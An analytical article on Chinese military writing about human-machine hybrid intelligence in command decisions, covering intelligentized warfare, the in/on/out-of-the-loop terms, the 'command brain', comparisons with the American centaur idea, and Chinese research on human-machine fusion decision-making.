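# Human-machine hybrid intelligence in Chinese military thinking on combat decisions

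## Intelligentized warfare and the three loop terms

Human-machine hybrid intelligence (人机混合智能) is problem-solving by a human and a machine, credited to the pair rather than to either alone. Some writers in and around China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, use the idea to describe a future headquarters in which commander and AI form one integrated decision system. Older writing described an officer using a computer as a tool. The idea is part of a larger theory that war is moving toward what the PLA calls intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), which relies mainly on AI.

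### From mechanized to intelligentized warfare

PLA authors usually tell the history of modern war in stages. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) describe these stages in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, based on their survey of Chinese articles for CNA, an American research organisation. Mechanized warfare, which covers most of the twentieth century, replaced human strength with machines. Its most important elements were platforms such as tanks, ships and aircraft, judged by how far they could travel and how much their ammunition could destroy. Informatized warfare began to take over in the 1990s. It emphasises the networks that join platforms together, and a side wins by collecting information and keeping it from the enemy. Intelligentized warfare adds autonomous weapons and AI, which is supposed to take over some of the work that humans did with the help of information systems.

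Definitions of intelligentized warfare leave open how much AI takes over from people. In November 2019, Xu Jinhua, Huang Heqing and Yuan Yi wrote in the newspaper China National Defense News that intelligentized warfare uses AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". Those verbs describe very different roles for AI. A better map display enhances a commander's intelligence, while a program that picks the targets replaces it.

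Chinese writers disagree about whether the third stage, intelligentized warfare, is really new. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes their differing views. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University argued in the journal Qianxian in 2019 that how an era produces goods determines how it fights, so an age of AI must bring its own form of war. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA Army Infantry College argued instead that intelligentized warfare is the highest form of informatized warfare, writing in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, on 9 March 2018. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a middle position in China Youth Daily on 4 April 2019. He reasoned that intelligentized warfare is continuous with informatized warfare because AI is an information technology, and that whether AI transforms war as mechanization or nuclear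 weapons did depends on how the technology develops. Iida considers this position the closest to common ground.

The third term reached official texts quickly. The Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a standard work on Chinese strategy, still listed only two modern stages, one built on materials and energy and the other on information. The government's 2015 defence white paper also used the term "informatization". In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go. According to Kania's *Command Confrontation* (2025), these wins set off a debate within the PLA about AI and the future of command. On 18 October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that the PLA would speed up "military intelligentization", a broader term that covers every military use of AI.

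The State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) was the first defence white paper to include the new stage, intelligentized warfare. Its official English version, quoted in a War on the Rocks article, describes war as moving towards "informationized warfare", with "intelligent warfare" "on the horizon". The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* translates the same Chinese words as "informatized" and "intelligentized". The phrase "on the horizon" is cautious. The government was forecasting intelligentized warfare before it had finished informatization, in which the Ministry of National Defense still claimed only "significant progress" in November 2020.

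The National Defense University's 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* brought the term into a textbook. Readers disagree about how significant this is. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre that published an English translation, calls the book a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, goes further and sees a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. This seems too strong, because Mayer quotes no passage from the book that establishes it, and the 2013 and 2020 editions come from different institutions, so a change between them may not reflect a change of policy. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, whose sample of articles runs to December 2020, concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of what intelligentized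 warfare basically is. The safer reading is that by 2020 the PLA was teaching officers the concept while PLA authors were still arguing about its content.

### Who is writing

The Party commands the armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, the Commission has headed two chains of command since the reforms of 2015 and 2016. One runs through five regional theater commands to the units that fight. The other runs through the headquarters of the services and handles administration. The Commission's departments sometimes publish on AI. In August 2016, its Joint Staff Department used the Party journal Qiushi to call for AI in the command system for joint operations. Such texts come from inside the chain of command, unlike most writing on hybrid intelligence.

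Most of that writing comes from researchers and teachers. The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's highest-level institute for research on military science, and its staff write about how future wars will work and how they should be commanded. The National Defense University educates officers, and its authors include specialists in joint operations and wargaming. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the engineering counterpart, where researchers build and test command software. An author's affiliation is therefore a clue to the kind of claim they are making. A strategist at the Academy may describe a machine that nobody has built, while an engineer at NUDT may report a program that works in a game but has never been used in combat.

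Many of these people publish in PLA Daily (解放军报), which USC Libraries identify as the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, first issued on 1 January 1956. It has no commercial side; according to State Media Monitor's *People’s Liberation Army Daily* (2026), the newspaper reports that neither it nor its staff engages in any business. A signed article there shows that someone at a named institution holds a view and that the army's editors found it fit to print, but not that the Commission has adopted the view or that any unit owns the equipment. Placement matters too, as the China Media Project pointed out when foreign media mistook a page-six editorial for an official memo; the same text on the front page would have deserved more thought.

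Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that newspaper contributors often leave out technical problems, so an article can reflect what its author wants fairly well but still be a poor guide to what Chinese engineers can deliver.

### Why speed matters

Much of the argument for bringing AI into command is based on the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop. The American air force officer John Boyd devised it to describe how fighters act under pressure, and armies everywhere have borrowed it. Observing means gathering signals, such as radar returns. Orienting means interpreting those signals to establish what an object is, whose it is and where it is going. The commander then decides what to do and somebody acts, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again. A side that completes the cycle faster can act on the current situation while its opponent is still responding to an earlier one.

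The Chinese writers surveyed by Pollpeter and Kerrigan expect AI to shorten the whole cycle, from collecting, transmitting and processing intelligence to making the decision. Some also conclude that this speed will favour whoever strikes first.

As software speeds up the rest of the cycle, the human commander becomes the main source of delay. Suppose one cycle takes sixty seconds, including fifteen for the commander's decision. If software cuts the other forty-five seconds to one, the cycle takes sixteen seconds and the commander accounts for nearly all of it. Any substantial further gain has to come from shortening the commander's fifteen seconds.

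Dong Jianmin drew that conclusion in China National Defense News on 13 February 2019. He argued that the brain and senses cannot take in large volumes of rapidly changing information, so decisions that rely on the commander alone come too late to be of much use. Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Science made a similar point about air defence in PLA Daily on 18 April 2019, warning that slow human reactions alone can cause failures.

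From 2015 Xi and other military leaders complained of "five incapables": some commanders, they said, could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article in their sample that argued for AI as a remedy for these failings, though software that proposes decisions would seem an obvious one. In print, at least, the case for AI rested on the limits of human beings in general.

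Speed helps only if the orientation is right. A machine that quickly mistakes an airliner for a bomber makes things worse. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report warnings from Chinese writers that corrupted or superfluous data can defeat AI systems, and that current AI handles only a specific range of problems and responds badly to new situations. These weaknesses particularly affect the orient step, which is also the hardest for a commander to check quickly.

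### In, on and out of the loop

Three informal phrases have become the usual shorthand for how much control a person keeps over such a system. *In the loop* does not appear in formal British or American doctrine, according to *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. The card notes one exception in US defence policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use.

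An air-defence battery shows what the phrases mean. It has a radar, a computer, a launcher with interceptor missiles and an officer at a console. The radar detects an incoming missile thirty kilometres away, flying at one kilometre per second, so it will hit in thirty seconds. The action in question is launching an interceptor.

With the officer *in the loop*, the computer tracks the object, labels it hostile and proposes an interceptor. It cannot launch the interceptor until the officer approves, so if the officer does nothing, the incoming missile is not intercepted.

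With the officer *on the loop*, the computer launches the interceptor by itself as soon as the object meets certain criteria. The officer watches the console and can stop the launch.

With the officer *out of the loop*, the computer also launches by itself, but nobody can approve or stop that particular launch. The officer may have switched on the automatic mode an hour earlier and chosen which part of the sky it covers. Someone can be held to account for that decision, but it was made about a class of launches rather than this specific one.

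In practice, if an officer is inattentive or overwhelmed, a system with the officer in the loop will not launch, while one with the officer on the loop will. The difference between being on the loop and out of it depends on time. If the radar detects the missile only three kilometres out, the officer has three seconds to notice the launch, judge it and cancel it. If nobody can press the stop button in time, the officer is out of the loop for that launch, even if the manual uses a different term.

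All three terms describe a person's relation to a particular action, although people often apply them to whole systems. In the first version of the battery, the officer is in the loop for the launch but probably out of the loop for the interceptor's steering in its last seconds, and may have had no part in the computer's labelling of the object as hostile. The British card gives the example of AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar and works out its own path to the target. The pilot is in the loop for the release but not for the guidance. The relation can also change during an operation, for instance when an officer who has been approving launches one at a time switches to automatic fire because twenty missiles appear at once. Calling the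 battery a "human-in-the-loop system" is therefore not very informative without naming the action and the moment.

The officer approves the launch because the screen shows a missile that the computer has labelled hostile. The decision is formally the officer's, but it is harder to say how much of it the officer actually made, and the difficulty grows as the computer moves from labelling objects to proposing plans.

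Kania finds the PLA "relatively pragmatic" in the international debate over these terms because its experts look for the arrangement that works best in battle and do not treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. Some propose that commander and machine should form a single decision-maker. In PLA Daily on 21 January 2020, Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen described a future "command brain" (指挥大脑) that extends the commander's own brain, whereas earlier command systems were tools outside it. In, on and out of the loop fit this arrangement badly because all three terms assume two parties, a machine that acts and a person who can or cannot approve or stop it. The British card adds *beside the loop* for a human and a machine that work as partners, but the term does not specify which partner can stop the other.

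## What Chinese writers mean by hybrid intelligence

The command brain that Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen described in January 2020 is an ambitious version of hybrid intelligence. Other Chinese writers use similar terms for much looser arrangements. It helps to compare these versions by whether the machine is a tool for the commander, a partner, or part of one system with the commander.

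### Tool, partner and one system

Suppose a brigade commander must get her troops across a river with three bridges.

If the machine is a tool, it gathers reports from scouts and drones and plots them on a map. The commander reads the map and picks a bridge. If the computer fails, she can reach the decision in the same way on paper, but more slowly.

If the machine is a partner, it works on its own part of the problem. It calculates how long each route takes and which bridges enemy guns can reach, while the commander judges whether the enemy has left one bridge unguarded as a trap. Each produces an answer, and a clerk could record both and note which one prevailed.

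If commander and machine form one system, the clerk can no longer separate the commander's answer from the machine's. The machine has influenced what the commander noticed, and her earlier choices have influenced what it calculated. The choice of bridge came out of this exchange, so credit and blame go to the pair.

Xu, Yang and Hu contrast machines that are external tools for the commander with machines that form a single system with the commander. According to Iida, the external tools are the command information systems of informatized warfare, which collect, manage, process and transmit information before the commander decides. In intelligentized warfare, AI takes part in every stage of command, the command brain fuses with the commander's own brain, and joint decision-making by human and machine becomes the main way to command.

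The command-brain article probably describes how a decision forms and leaves the right to decide with a person. Xu and Yang, who wrote it with a third writer, had published another piece in PLA Daily a week earlier, on 14 January 2020, with Fu Wanjuan, on what does *not* change in intelligentized warfare. Iida lists that earlier piece among the articles that stress the importance of the human role.

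The partner relation appears in an article by Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao in PLA Daily on 11 July 2019. They expected unmanned forces to become the main actors in combat, usually working with manned forces and sometimes alone. They argued that this would change humans and machines from master and servant into partners that complement each other. They were writing about forces in the field, and "partner" describes a drone flying beside a piloted aircraft quite well, because the drone has its own body and task. The word fits a planning program in a headquarters less well, because the program has neither and its output matters only through what the commander or other machines do with it.

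A PLA Daily article of 18 March 2021 on precision strikes applies the partner relation to choosing targets, a task closer to command, but still describes the human and machine contributions separately. In its account, software sorts reports from sensors and open sources on the internet, recognises faces and other features, and predicts where a target will move, while people contribute their thinking and experience. Together they identify the core of the enemy's command system and other key targets.

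Some Chinese scholars still see AI as a tool. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance), argue that current AI is essentially a tool that processes data by explicit rules. Jia Zifang teaches at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong at Peking University, both civilian institutions. They expect AI to produce informatized warfare with more intelligent units, a smaller change than most PLA authors predict. The phrase "explicit rules" is questionable, because a neural network follows explicit arithmetic but learns the rule for recognising a tank through training, without an engineer writing it down. Their broader point still holds, since software can speed up the OODA loop while remaining a tool rather than a partner.

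### Several different brains

Chinese writers often use the word "brain" in this literature, and they do not always mean the commander's. A PLA Daily article of 18 May 2021 compares sensors to points of touch and communications networks to nerves, and credits AI with improving the thinking of the army's "brain". Here the brain belongs to the whole force. Li Minghai distinguishes several kinds of machine-aided decision, including one he calls the "cloud brain", a network hub that connects scattered units.

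Peng Hai, Liu Xiaoliang and Zhang Fulin wrote in PLA Daily on 30 March 2023 that a commander's staff serves as an "external brain" (外脑), helping with decisions, controlling operations and evaluating plans through wargames. They expected an AI "intelligent brain" (智脑) to take over more and more of this work, until "intelligent staff officers" replaced the large human staff.

This would change a headquarters a great deal, but it would not fuse the commander's mind with a machine. Software would advise her, as majors and colonels once did. Peng, Liu and Zhang also wanted rules on when and how the commander steps in, so that operations always follow her intent. Whether their "brain" is a tool or a partner depends on how much of the staff's independent thinking it takes over.

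Chinese sources also discuss literally joining brain and machine. Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* (2019) quotes a definition of intelligent operations from Xinhua, the state news agency, that includes "brain-machine fusion" among its core concepts. Kania's *Minds at War* (2020) describes Chinese interest in command through brain-machine integration and suggests that combining human and machine intelligence could bring a military advantage as the mental demands on commanders grow. Electrodes would make the phrase "extension of the brain" literal, but Xu, Yang and Hu's argument, as Iida presents it, does not depend on them. A screen and a keyboard could be enough if the exchange between commander and machine were close and continuous.

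The command brain is still a goal, whichever version an author has in mind. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that PLA researchers identify AI-enabled command and control as the next development, though a distant one. She sees simulations as one way to produce training data for an eventual command brain. She lists obstacles including political risk, bias, unreliability, and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people.

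### The civilian definitions

Civilian researchers were studying hybrid intelligence before most of these articles appeared. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which promotes research on hybrid-augmented intelligence (混合增强智能), among other fields (English translation in DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the same field. Zheng Nanning and most of his co-authors worked at Xi'an Jiaotong University, and one worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Neither institution belongs to the PLA.

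The two words in their paper's subtitle, "collaboration and cognition", correspond to two ways of bringing human intelligence into a machine. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 review in a Chinese electronics journal, explains both. The first is for a person to take part while the system is working, and the second is for engineers to build a model of human thinking into the machine.

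Collaboration needs a person each time the system is used, to correct the machine, supply what it lacks or choose between its answers, while a cognitive model needs people when engineers design it and perhaps none when it runs. A program that imitated how experienced officers read terrain could count as hybrid-augmented intelligence in this second sense even if no officer took part in using it. The review recommends collaboration for uncertain, open-ended tasks, and the cognitive model for more predictable ones that a machine can lead.

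If hybrid intelligence means that a human and a machine solve a problem together, a machine with a built-in model of human thinking does not qualify. Chinese technical papers may still call such a machine "hybrid", so readers cannot assume from the word that a human is involved.

Human-machine fusion intelligence (人机融合智能) requires more of the human. According to *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, people contribute intuition and an understanding of context, and handle unstructured problems and ethically difficult decisions. Machines calculate quickly and analyze large amounts of data. The review calls this a "partnership", so a definition of *fusion* can still describe two parties with separate strengths.

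The same review places fusion between weak AI, which handles particular tasks, and strong AI, which would match human intelligence in general. That could mean the human contribution is needed only until machines can manage without it. Military authors who give the commander a permanent place would have to reject that implication or justify the commander's role on grounds other than ability.

Liu Wei, a prominent Chinese writer on human-machine fusion, has added a third element, the environment. The title of his 2024 book with Tan Wenhui and Liu Xin translates as *Human-Machine Environment System Intelligence: Beyond Human-Machine Fusion*. The idea of treating human, machine and environment as one engineering problem is older in China; a talk on it by the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen appeared in conference proceedings in 1993. A commander's environment includes an enemy who is trying to mislead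 both her and her software. A definition that covers only the human and the machine leaves out this enemy, and a pair that performs well in a laboratory may do badly under deception.

How much PLA authors took from this civilian work is hard to establish. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing wrote of "collaborative intelligence" (协同智能) between humans and machines in PLA Daily in March 2018, eight months after the State Council's plan, so influence is plausible. But PLA interest in AI predates the plan. Kania (2021) cites a January 2016 PLA Daily article in which Pang Hongliang announced the beginning of an "intelligentisation" revolution in military affairs. The civilian texts did not start the PLA's discussion, though they may have supplied some of the language for joining human and machine.

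### An unsettled vocabulary

Iida found that PLA authors had no fixed term for cooperation between humans and AI in command. They wrote of "human-machine joint decision making" (人机共同决策), "human-machine mixed decisions" (人机混合决定) and "human-machine joint decisions" (人机共同决定). He took this variety as a sign that they had not agreed on how to divide the work between humans and AI, and expected the terms to become more consistent if they did. Other authors preferred 协同, a word for coordination. Kania cites Lu Zhisheng, who in PLA Daily on 17 October 2018 called "human-machine cooperation" (人机协同) the typical style of intelligentized operations.

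Four Chinese words do most of the work, and each suggests a somewhat different relation.

| Word | Plain meaning | Relation it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 协同 | Coordinated, collaborative | Two parties with separate jobs | 人机协同 |
| 共同 | Joint, shared | Two parties taking one decision | 人机共同决策 |
| 混合 | Mixed, hybrid | Two ingredients in one result | 人机混合智能 |
| 融合 | Fused, integrated | One system | 人机融合智能 |

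Authors do not keep to these distinctions. Zhao and You used the language of integration for what they called partners.

Translation adds to the confusion. Two articles in the same 2022 issue of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence's bulletin have 人机融合智能 in their Chinese titles, but one translates it as "human-machine fusion intelligence" and the other as "human-machine integration intelligence". In 2012 Wu Zhaohui and Zheng Nenggan translated 混合智能, literally "hybrid intelligence", as "cyborg intelligence", which would suggest implants to a reader who saw only the English.

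Chinese writers had not settled on common terms by 2025. One review, *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, uses "fusion" as the general term and divides it into human-led, machine-led and collaborative decisions. It also describes the field as in its infancy, without a unified theory.

Its use of the loop terms shows that authors can use the same phrase to mean very different things. It describes a human *in* the loop as having final authority and responsibility, with the machine as an auxiliary tool. It describes a human *on* the loop as having the same right to decide as the machine, while monitoring it and stepping in where it cannot cope. In English, "on the loop" does not usually imply this equality.

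The review uses "fusion" even more broadly in its military examples. All eight are American systems, including Aegis, which detects, tracks and destroys aircraft, missiles and ships, and the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which calculates and coordinates fire missions. If the latter counts as human-machine fusion, the term covers ordinary decision-support systems, and Xu, Yang and Hu's contrast between an external tool and a command brain disappears. The label an author chooses is therefore weak evidence, and it is more useful to ask what the machine does and what remains for the commander to do.

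### Three programs at the river

The brigade commander at the river can try this question on three programs.

The simplest is a map display that shows the bridges, her own units and the enemy's known positions. This is a tool, and calling it hybrid intelligence adds nothing. The case is less clear if the software also labels a column of vehicles as enemy armour and hides vehicles it classes as harmless. She still picks the bridge, but the software has done part of the orienting before she looks.

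The next program proposes plans, offering three crossings in order of preference, and she approves the first. She has formally decided, but her approval has added little intelligence to the solution. If joint problem-solving requires both to contribute, this hardly qualifies. It comes closer, with the program working as a partner, if she replies that the engineers must stay in reserve, the program draws up new plans, and she spots a weakness in one of them.

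The last program learns her preferences. Suppose it scores each plan by adding the hours the crossing takes to the expected casualties multiplied by a weight, *w*, with the lowest score ranked first:

score = hours + *w* × casualties

Taking the northern bridge requires four hours and causes thirty casualties, while the southern bridge requires seven hours and causes ten. The program adds each plan's hours to *w* times its casualties and ranks the lower score first. If engineers set *w* at 0.1 for everyone, the northern plan scores 4 + 3 = 7 and the southern plan 7 + 1 = 8, so north ranks first. If the program instead estimates *w* from the commander's decisions in past exercises, and she has accepted long delays to save lives, *w* might be 0.25. North then scores 11.5 and south 9.5, so south ranks first, as it does for any *w* above 0.15.

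It is hard to say whose idea the southern bridge was. The program estimated time and casualties, then weighed them as it had learned to from her earlier choices, though she never stated that weight and might not recognise it. If she accepts the recommendation and the program learns from that choice too, its estimate of her preferences will depend partly on its own earlier advice. Of the three programs, this one comes closest to an integrated decision system, and it gives "extension of the commander's brain" a fairly concrete meaning. But a weight learned in exercises, where nobody dies, could be wrong in war, and a successor who took over the program without resetting it would inherit her tolerance for casualties.

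The review *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* describes a method by Wang Yuhu and colleagues, intended for military command and emergency response. The method combines battlefield intelligence with experts' rules to produce suggestions. One limitation, according to the review, is that its model of an individual's decision preferences needs to be calibrated in advance.

All three programs can leave the final choice to the commander, so all three can be decision-support systems. Whether the commander and the machine form one system depends on how the decision is made, not on who has the authority to make it.

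### The American centaur

American writers call a similar idea the centaur, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, take the term from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Scharre argued that the best systems would create "hybrid cognitive architectures that leverage the advantages of each". He based this on chess, in which a human and a program together could play better than either alone.

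The opposite of the centaur is the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Here the machine directs and people carry out its instructions, as in warehouses where algorithms tell workers which goods to fetch. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox expect tactical and operational command to move in this direction because speed brings an advantage. They note that even in centaur chess, the human adds nothing when a move must be made in thirty to sixty seconds. They want strategic leaders to resist this change and remain centaurs, with human judgement at the centre.

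Much of this would fit in PLA Daily. Li Minghai also assigns creativity and flexibility to the human and speed and precision to the machine. The similarity is not surprising. Kania's 2017 essay *数字化*, in The Strategy Bridge, links early PLA thinking on AI to Chinese study of the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort of the mid-2010s to keep America's military lead through new technology, including human-machine teams. Kania later found that the PLA had also closely studied American and Russian concepts of command. The civilian literature also draws on some American work. The 2025 Chinese review of fusion cites "Man-computer symbiosis", a 1960 paper by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider.

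Closer integration is also an ambition outside China. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, which the US National Defense University published in August, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose command systems that continually synchronise human judgement, AI and the "cognitive ecosystem" in which an operation takes place. This would integrate humans and AI more closely than having a commander consult an AI assistant.

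The writers differ most clearly in how much they claim. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox recommend the centaur as a way for senior leaders to use AI, and they accept that the minotaur may suit lower levels of command. Xu, Yang and Hu present joint decision-making by humans and machines as the normal form of command in a new stage of warfare. The mechanism is much the same, but the Chinese version includes a theory of history in which command has to develop this way.

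China's leaders may also have a political motive for adopting AI-enabled command that has little to do with the centaur. Nouwens suggests that if corruption continues in the senior ranks, the PLA leadership could use such systems to bypass disloyal officers. This is her conjecture, not a reported plan. Such a use would also conflict with the idea of the command brain as an extension of the commander's mind, because leaders would be installing the system to guard against that commander.

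## How commander and machine are meant to decide together

*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 review by Li Zhe and nine co-authors, offers a general framework for how commander and machine can reach decisions together.

The co-authors include Xu Mingliang and Li Yafei, computer scientists at Zhengzhou University, a civilian university in Henan province. Most of the funding came from civilian bodies such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China, but one grant came from an Ocean Defense Technology Innovation Center that belongs to the defence industry. Some of the authors have also done research on aircraft carrier operations. Li Yafei led a 2023 paper on how people and machines can jointly plan the servicing of carrier aircraft, and Wang Ke led one on recognising the state of an aircraft as it lands. The review is therefore civilian engineering research written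 with military uses in mind, not a PLA document. Its framework covers hospitals and cars as well as headquarters.

The framework has two layers. In the situational awareness layer, the system collects and combines different kinds of data and analyses the situation. In the collaborative decision-making layer, the human and machine decide what to do, with either one leading or both working as equals. Little of this is specifically Chinese. The awareness layer borrows from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, in which a person perceives things, understands them and predicts what they will do next, and from the American JDL model of data fusion.

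### From sensor reports to an order

Suppose the brigade commander has chosen the southern bridge, and half her troops are across when new reports come in. A drone films vehicles on a road north of the river, a radar picks up movement, a signals unit intercepts radio traffic, and a scout reports engine noise by voice. Software turns each report into a record with a place, a time, a type of object and a degree of confidence. The staff did their part of this step earlier, when they told the system which roads to watch and so determined what it would miss.

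The software must then work out how many enemy columns there are, since four reports may describe one column or several. Merging two columns into one would make the commander underestimate the threat, while counting one column twice could lead her to send her reserve after vehicles that do not exist. The software passes the combined picture to a staff officer, who can send back a correction if he knows something missing from the data, such as that the scout's watch is ten minutes slow. Large language models can help to combine text, images and sound, but *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* lists heavy computing costs and "cross-modal" hallucination among the weaknesses of this approach. A model might, for instance, connect a radio message to an unrelated vehicle in a photograph. The review's example application is customer service, where such a mistake matters much less.

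The next question is what the column intends. *Single Target Situational Awareness in Naval Warfare Based on Environmental Feature Fusion* describes a Chinese program that infers an enemy's intention from a target's behavior over time and its surroundings. One neural network picks out patterns in the data, and another processes the sequence both forwards and backwards. In experiments, adding the surroundings made the inferences more accurate. But an enemy who knows which signs the program relies on can fake them, and this is where the commander can contribute most. She may find it odd that the column is driving in daylight with its radios on. If the software has a way to accept her doubts, she can enter this as a reason to question the probable intention it has inferred.

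Wang Yuhu and Liu Wei's command-support method combines battlefield intelligence with experts' rules. According to the review, it depends on high-quality data labelled by people, and human and machine work together less efficiently when the situation changes suddenly. That is a serious limitation for a commander in the middle of an operation such as a river crossing.

The commander has to tell the program what a good outcome would be before it can propose a plan. She might want a bridge kept open until dark, the engineers kept in reserve and no shelling of a nearby village. The program converts these wishes into goals and limits. If she forgets to mention the village, the program will treat it like any other piece of ground.

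The program can then search for plans. *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for recommending a plan into four families.

| Family | How it finds a plan | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Scores a fixed list of plans by formula and expert judgement | Stable situations with agreed measures of success | Depends heavily on assumptions and on the experts |
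| Search | Tries many possible plans and keeps the best | Stable problems with clear limits | Handles uncertainty badly, and results vary in quality |
| Reasoning | Applies rules or compares past cases | Problems with fairly complete rules and enough examples | People must write the rules, which takes much labour |
| Learning | Trains a model on many examples | Fast-changing problems with clear rules and ample data | Needs complete data, long training and much computing power |

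Only the learning methods suit fast-changing problems, but they also need clear rules and complete data. Those conditions exist in wargames but not in war, so the shortage of trustworthy data that Nouwens reported most limits the methods commanders would most want. The scheme that Jiao and colleagues submitted in October 2023 has no separate place for large language models, which PLA researchers have since taken up. Kania reports that some of these researchers suggest building future command systems around several "C2-AI" agents, programs based on language models that would each handle part of command and control. She expects language models to help generate courses of action, but expects their limitations to persist in conditions as uncertain as a real battlefield.

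Suppose the program offers three plans and simulates each one. The commander rejects one because it uses the engineers, asks how another would work if the column turned out to be a decoy, and picks the third, which moves a reserve battalion to the northern bank. Software drafts the movement orders and checks whether the roads can carry the vehicles. She approves the orders, the units acknowledge them, and their reports start the process again.

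By the time the commander approves a plan, the software has narrowed perhaps hundreds down to three. She could have intervened at each step only if someone had shown her that she had a choice.

### Who leads

*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* assigns the lead mostly by how uncertain the task is. The machine leads when the procedure is fairly fixed and outside influences are few, as in factory scheduling, and people step in only when a case becomes complicated. In the brigade, the machine might take the lead in assigning fuel trucks to battalions.

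The human leads when the problem is open-ended. In the review's description, a person poses the problem, sets its goals and scope, plans how to solve it and works through it in stages with the machine's help. Whether to cross the river at all would be one such decision. The collaborative mode is for problems in between, where the future is uncertain but people already have good theories. The review's example is traffic planning, and a reasonable military equivalent is the order in which units cross the bridge.

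This scheme works better for factories than for armies, because a factory has no enemy trying to make its schedule unpredictable. The fuel plan is routine until artillery hits the depot, but then the plan may decide whether the crossing succeeds. The mode has to change in the middle of the task, and a person or the machine has to notice that the change is needed. The review lists adjusting the division of tasks to changing conditions as a problem that still needs work.

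Research on cars illustrates the difficulty. Huang Chao and colleagues designed a system that shifts control between a driver and an automated vehicle when the automation begins to fail. The software continually calculates how much influence each should have. According to the review, handing control to a tired driver fails more often. A commander in her third day of fighting is likely to be tired, and the machine would be handing her the problems it could not solve. A related method by Feng Xueyang and colleagues trains a model when to bring a person in, so that it does so less often. The method adapts poorly to changes in real time and needs adjusting to each person's preferences.

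The review describes human and machine as equals in the collaborative mode, but a brigade can carry out only one order. Equality does not settle which order to follow if the commander wants to hold the reserve and the program recommends moving it. The review also states that fusion systems cannot operate independently where safety is critical, because trust between human and machine is imperfect and ethical constraints apply. That would favour letting the human break a tie, but it also makes the two less equal than the review's description suggests.

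### Ways of joining the two

Human and machine can share a decision through a loose division of labour, in which each handles the tasks it does better and passes on the result. *Strategic Enhancement of C-UAS through Advanced Human-Computer Collaborative Command and Control Mechanism* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes human-computer collaboration for defence against drones, where intelligence comes from many sources and threats follow complex patterns. Dividing the work saves time, but the officer receives the machine's part as a finished product, which she can hardly check if she has ten seconds.

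A shared picture of the situation links commander and machine more closely. *Dark Situation Evaluating* (Li Chaochao, Cheng Lanhui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to reveal parts of a situation that ordinary displays leave hidden. It uses augmented reality, which lays computer images over the physical world. A person repeatedly observes the combined scene, interacts with it and analyses what may happen next, while the machine does the computing. The researchers tested the system on a partly physical, partly simulated electronic sand table representing aircraft support on a carrier. Decisions made with it were better than those based on conventional displays. This is one of the more concrete Chinese demonstrations of human and machine working on one picture, but carrier-deck support involves cooperating crews, and the test included no opponent trying to deceive the system.

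An officer can look at a shared display and miss the symbol that matters. *Assessment of commanders' situation awareness* addresses this problem with a model of naval commanders that combines how they distribute attention with a simulation of how they think. Such a model could in principle help a command system estimate what the commander has taken in from the display.

Human feedback connects commander and machine over a longer period. After an exercise, officers mark which of the machine's plans were good, and engineers adjust the model to produce similar plans more often. To save the officers' time, the model can select only the cases where its output is uncertain for them to review. A. Nikitin applied this approach, called active learning, to deciding which equipment in a power grid to repair first. It reduced the cost of labelling data but slowed decisions, according to *Human-Machine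 Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*. Shi Zijing and colleagues used feedback to teach a program an individual's moral values in text-based games. The program made worse decisions when the feedback came late. In war, feedback comes late and is hard to interpret, because the officers who could best explain why a plan failed may be dead, and a bad plan sometimes succeeds through luck.

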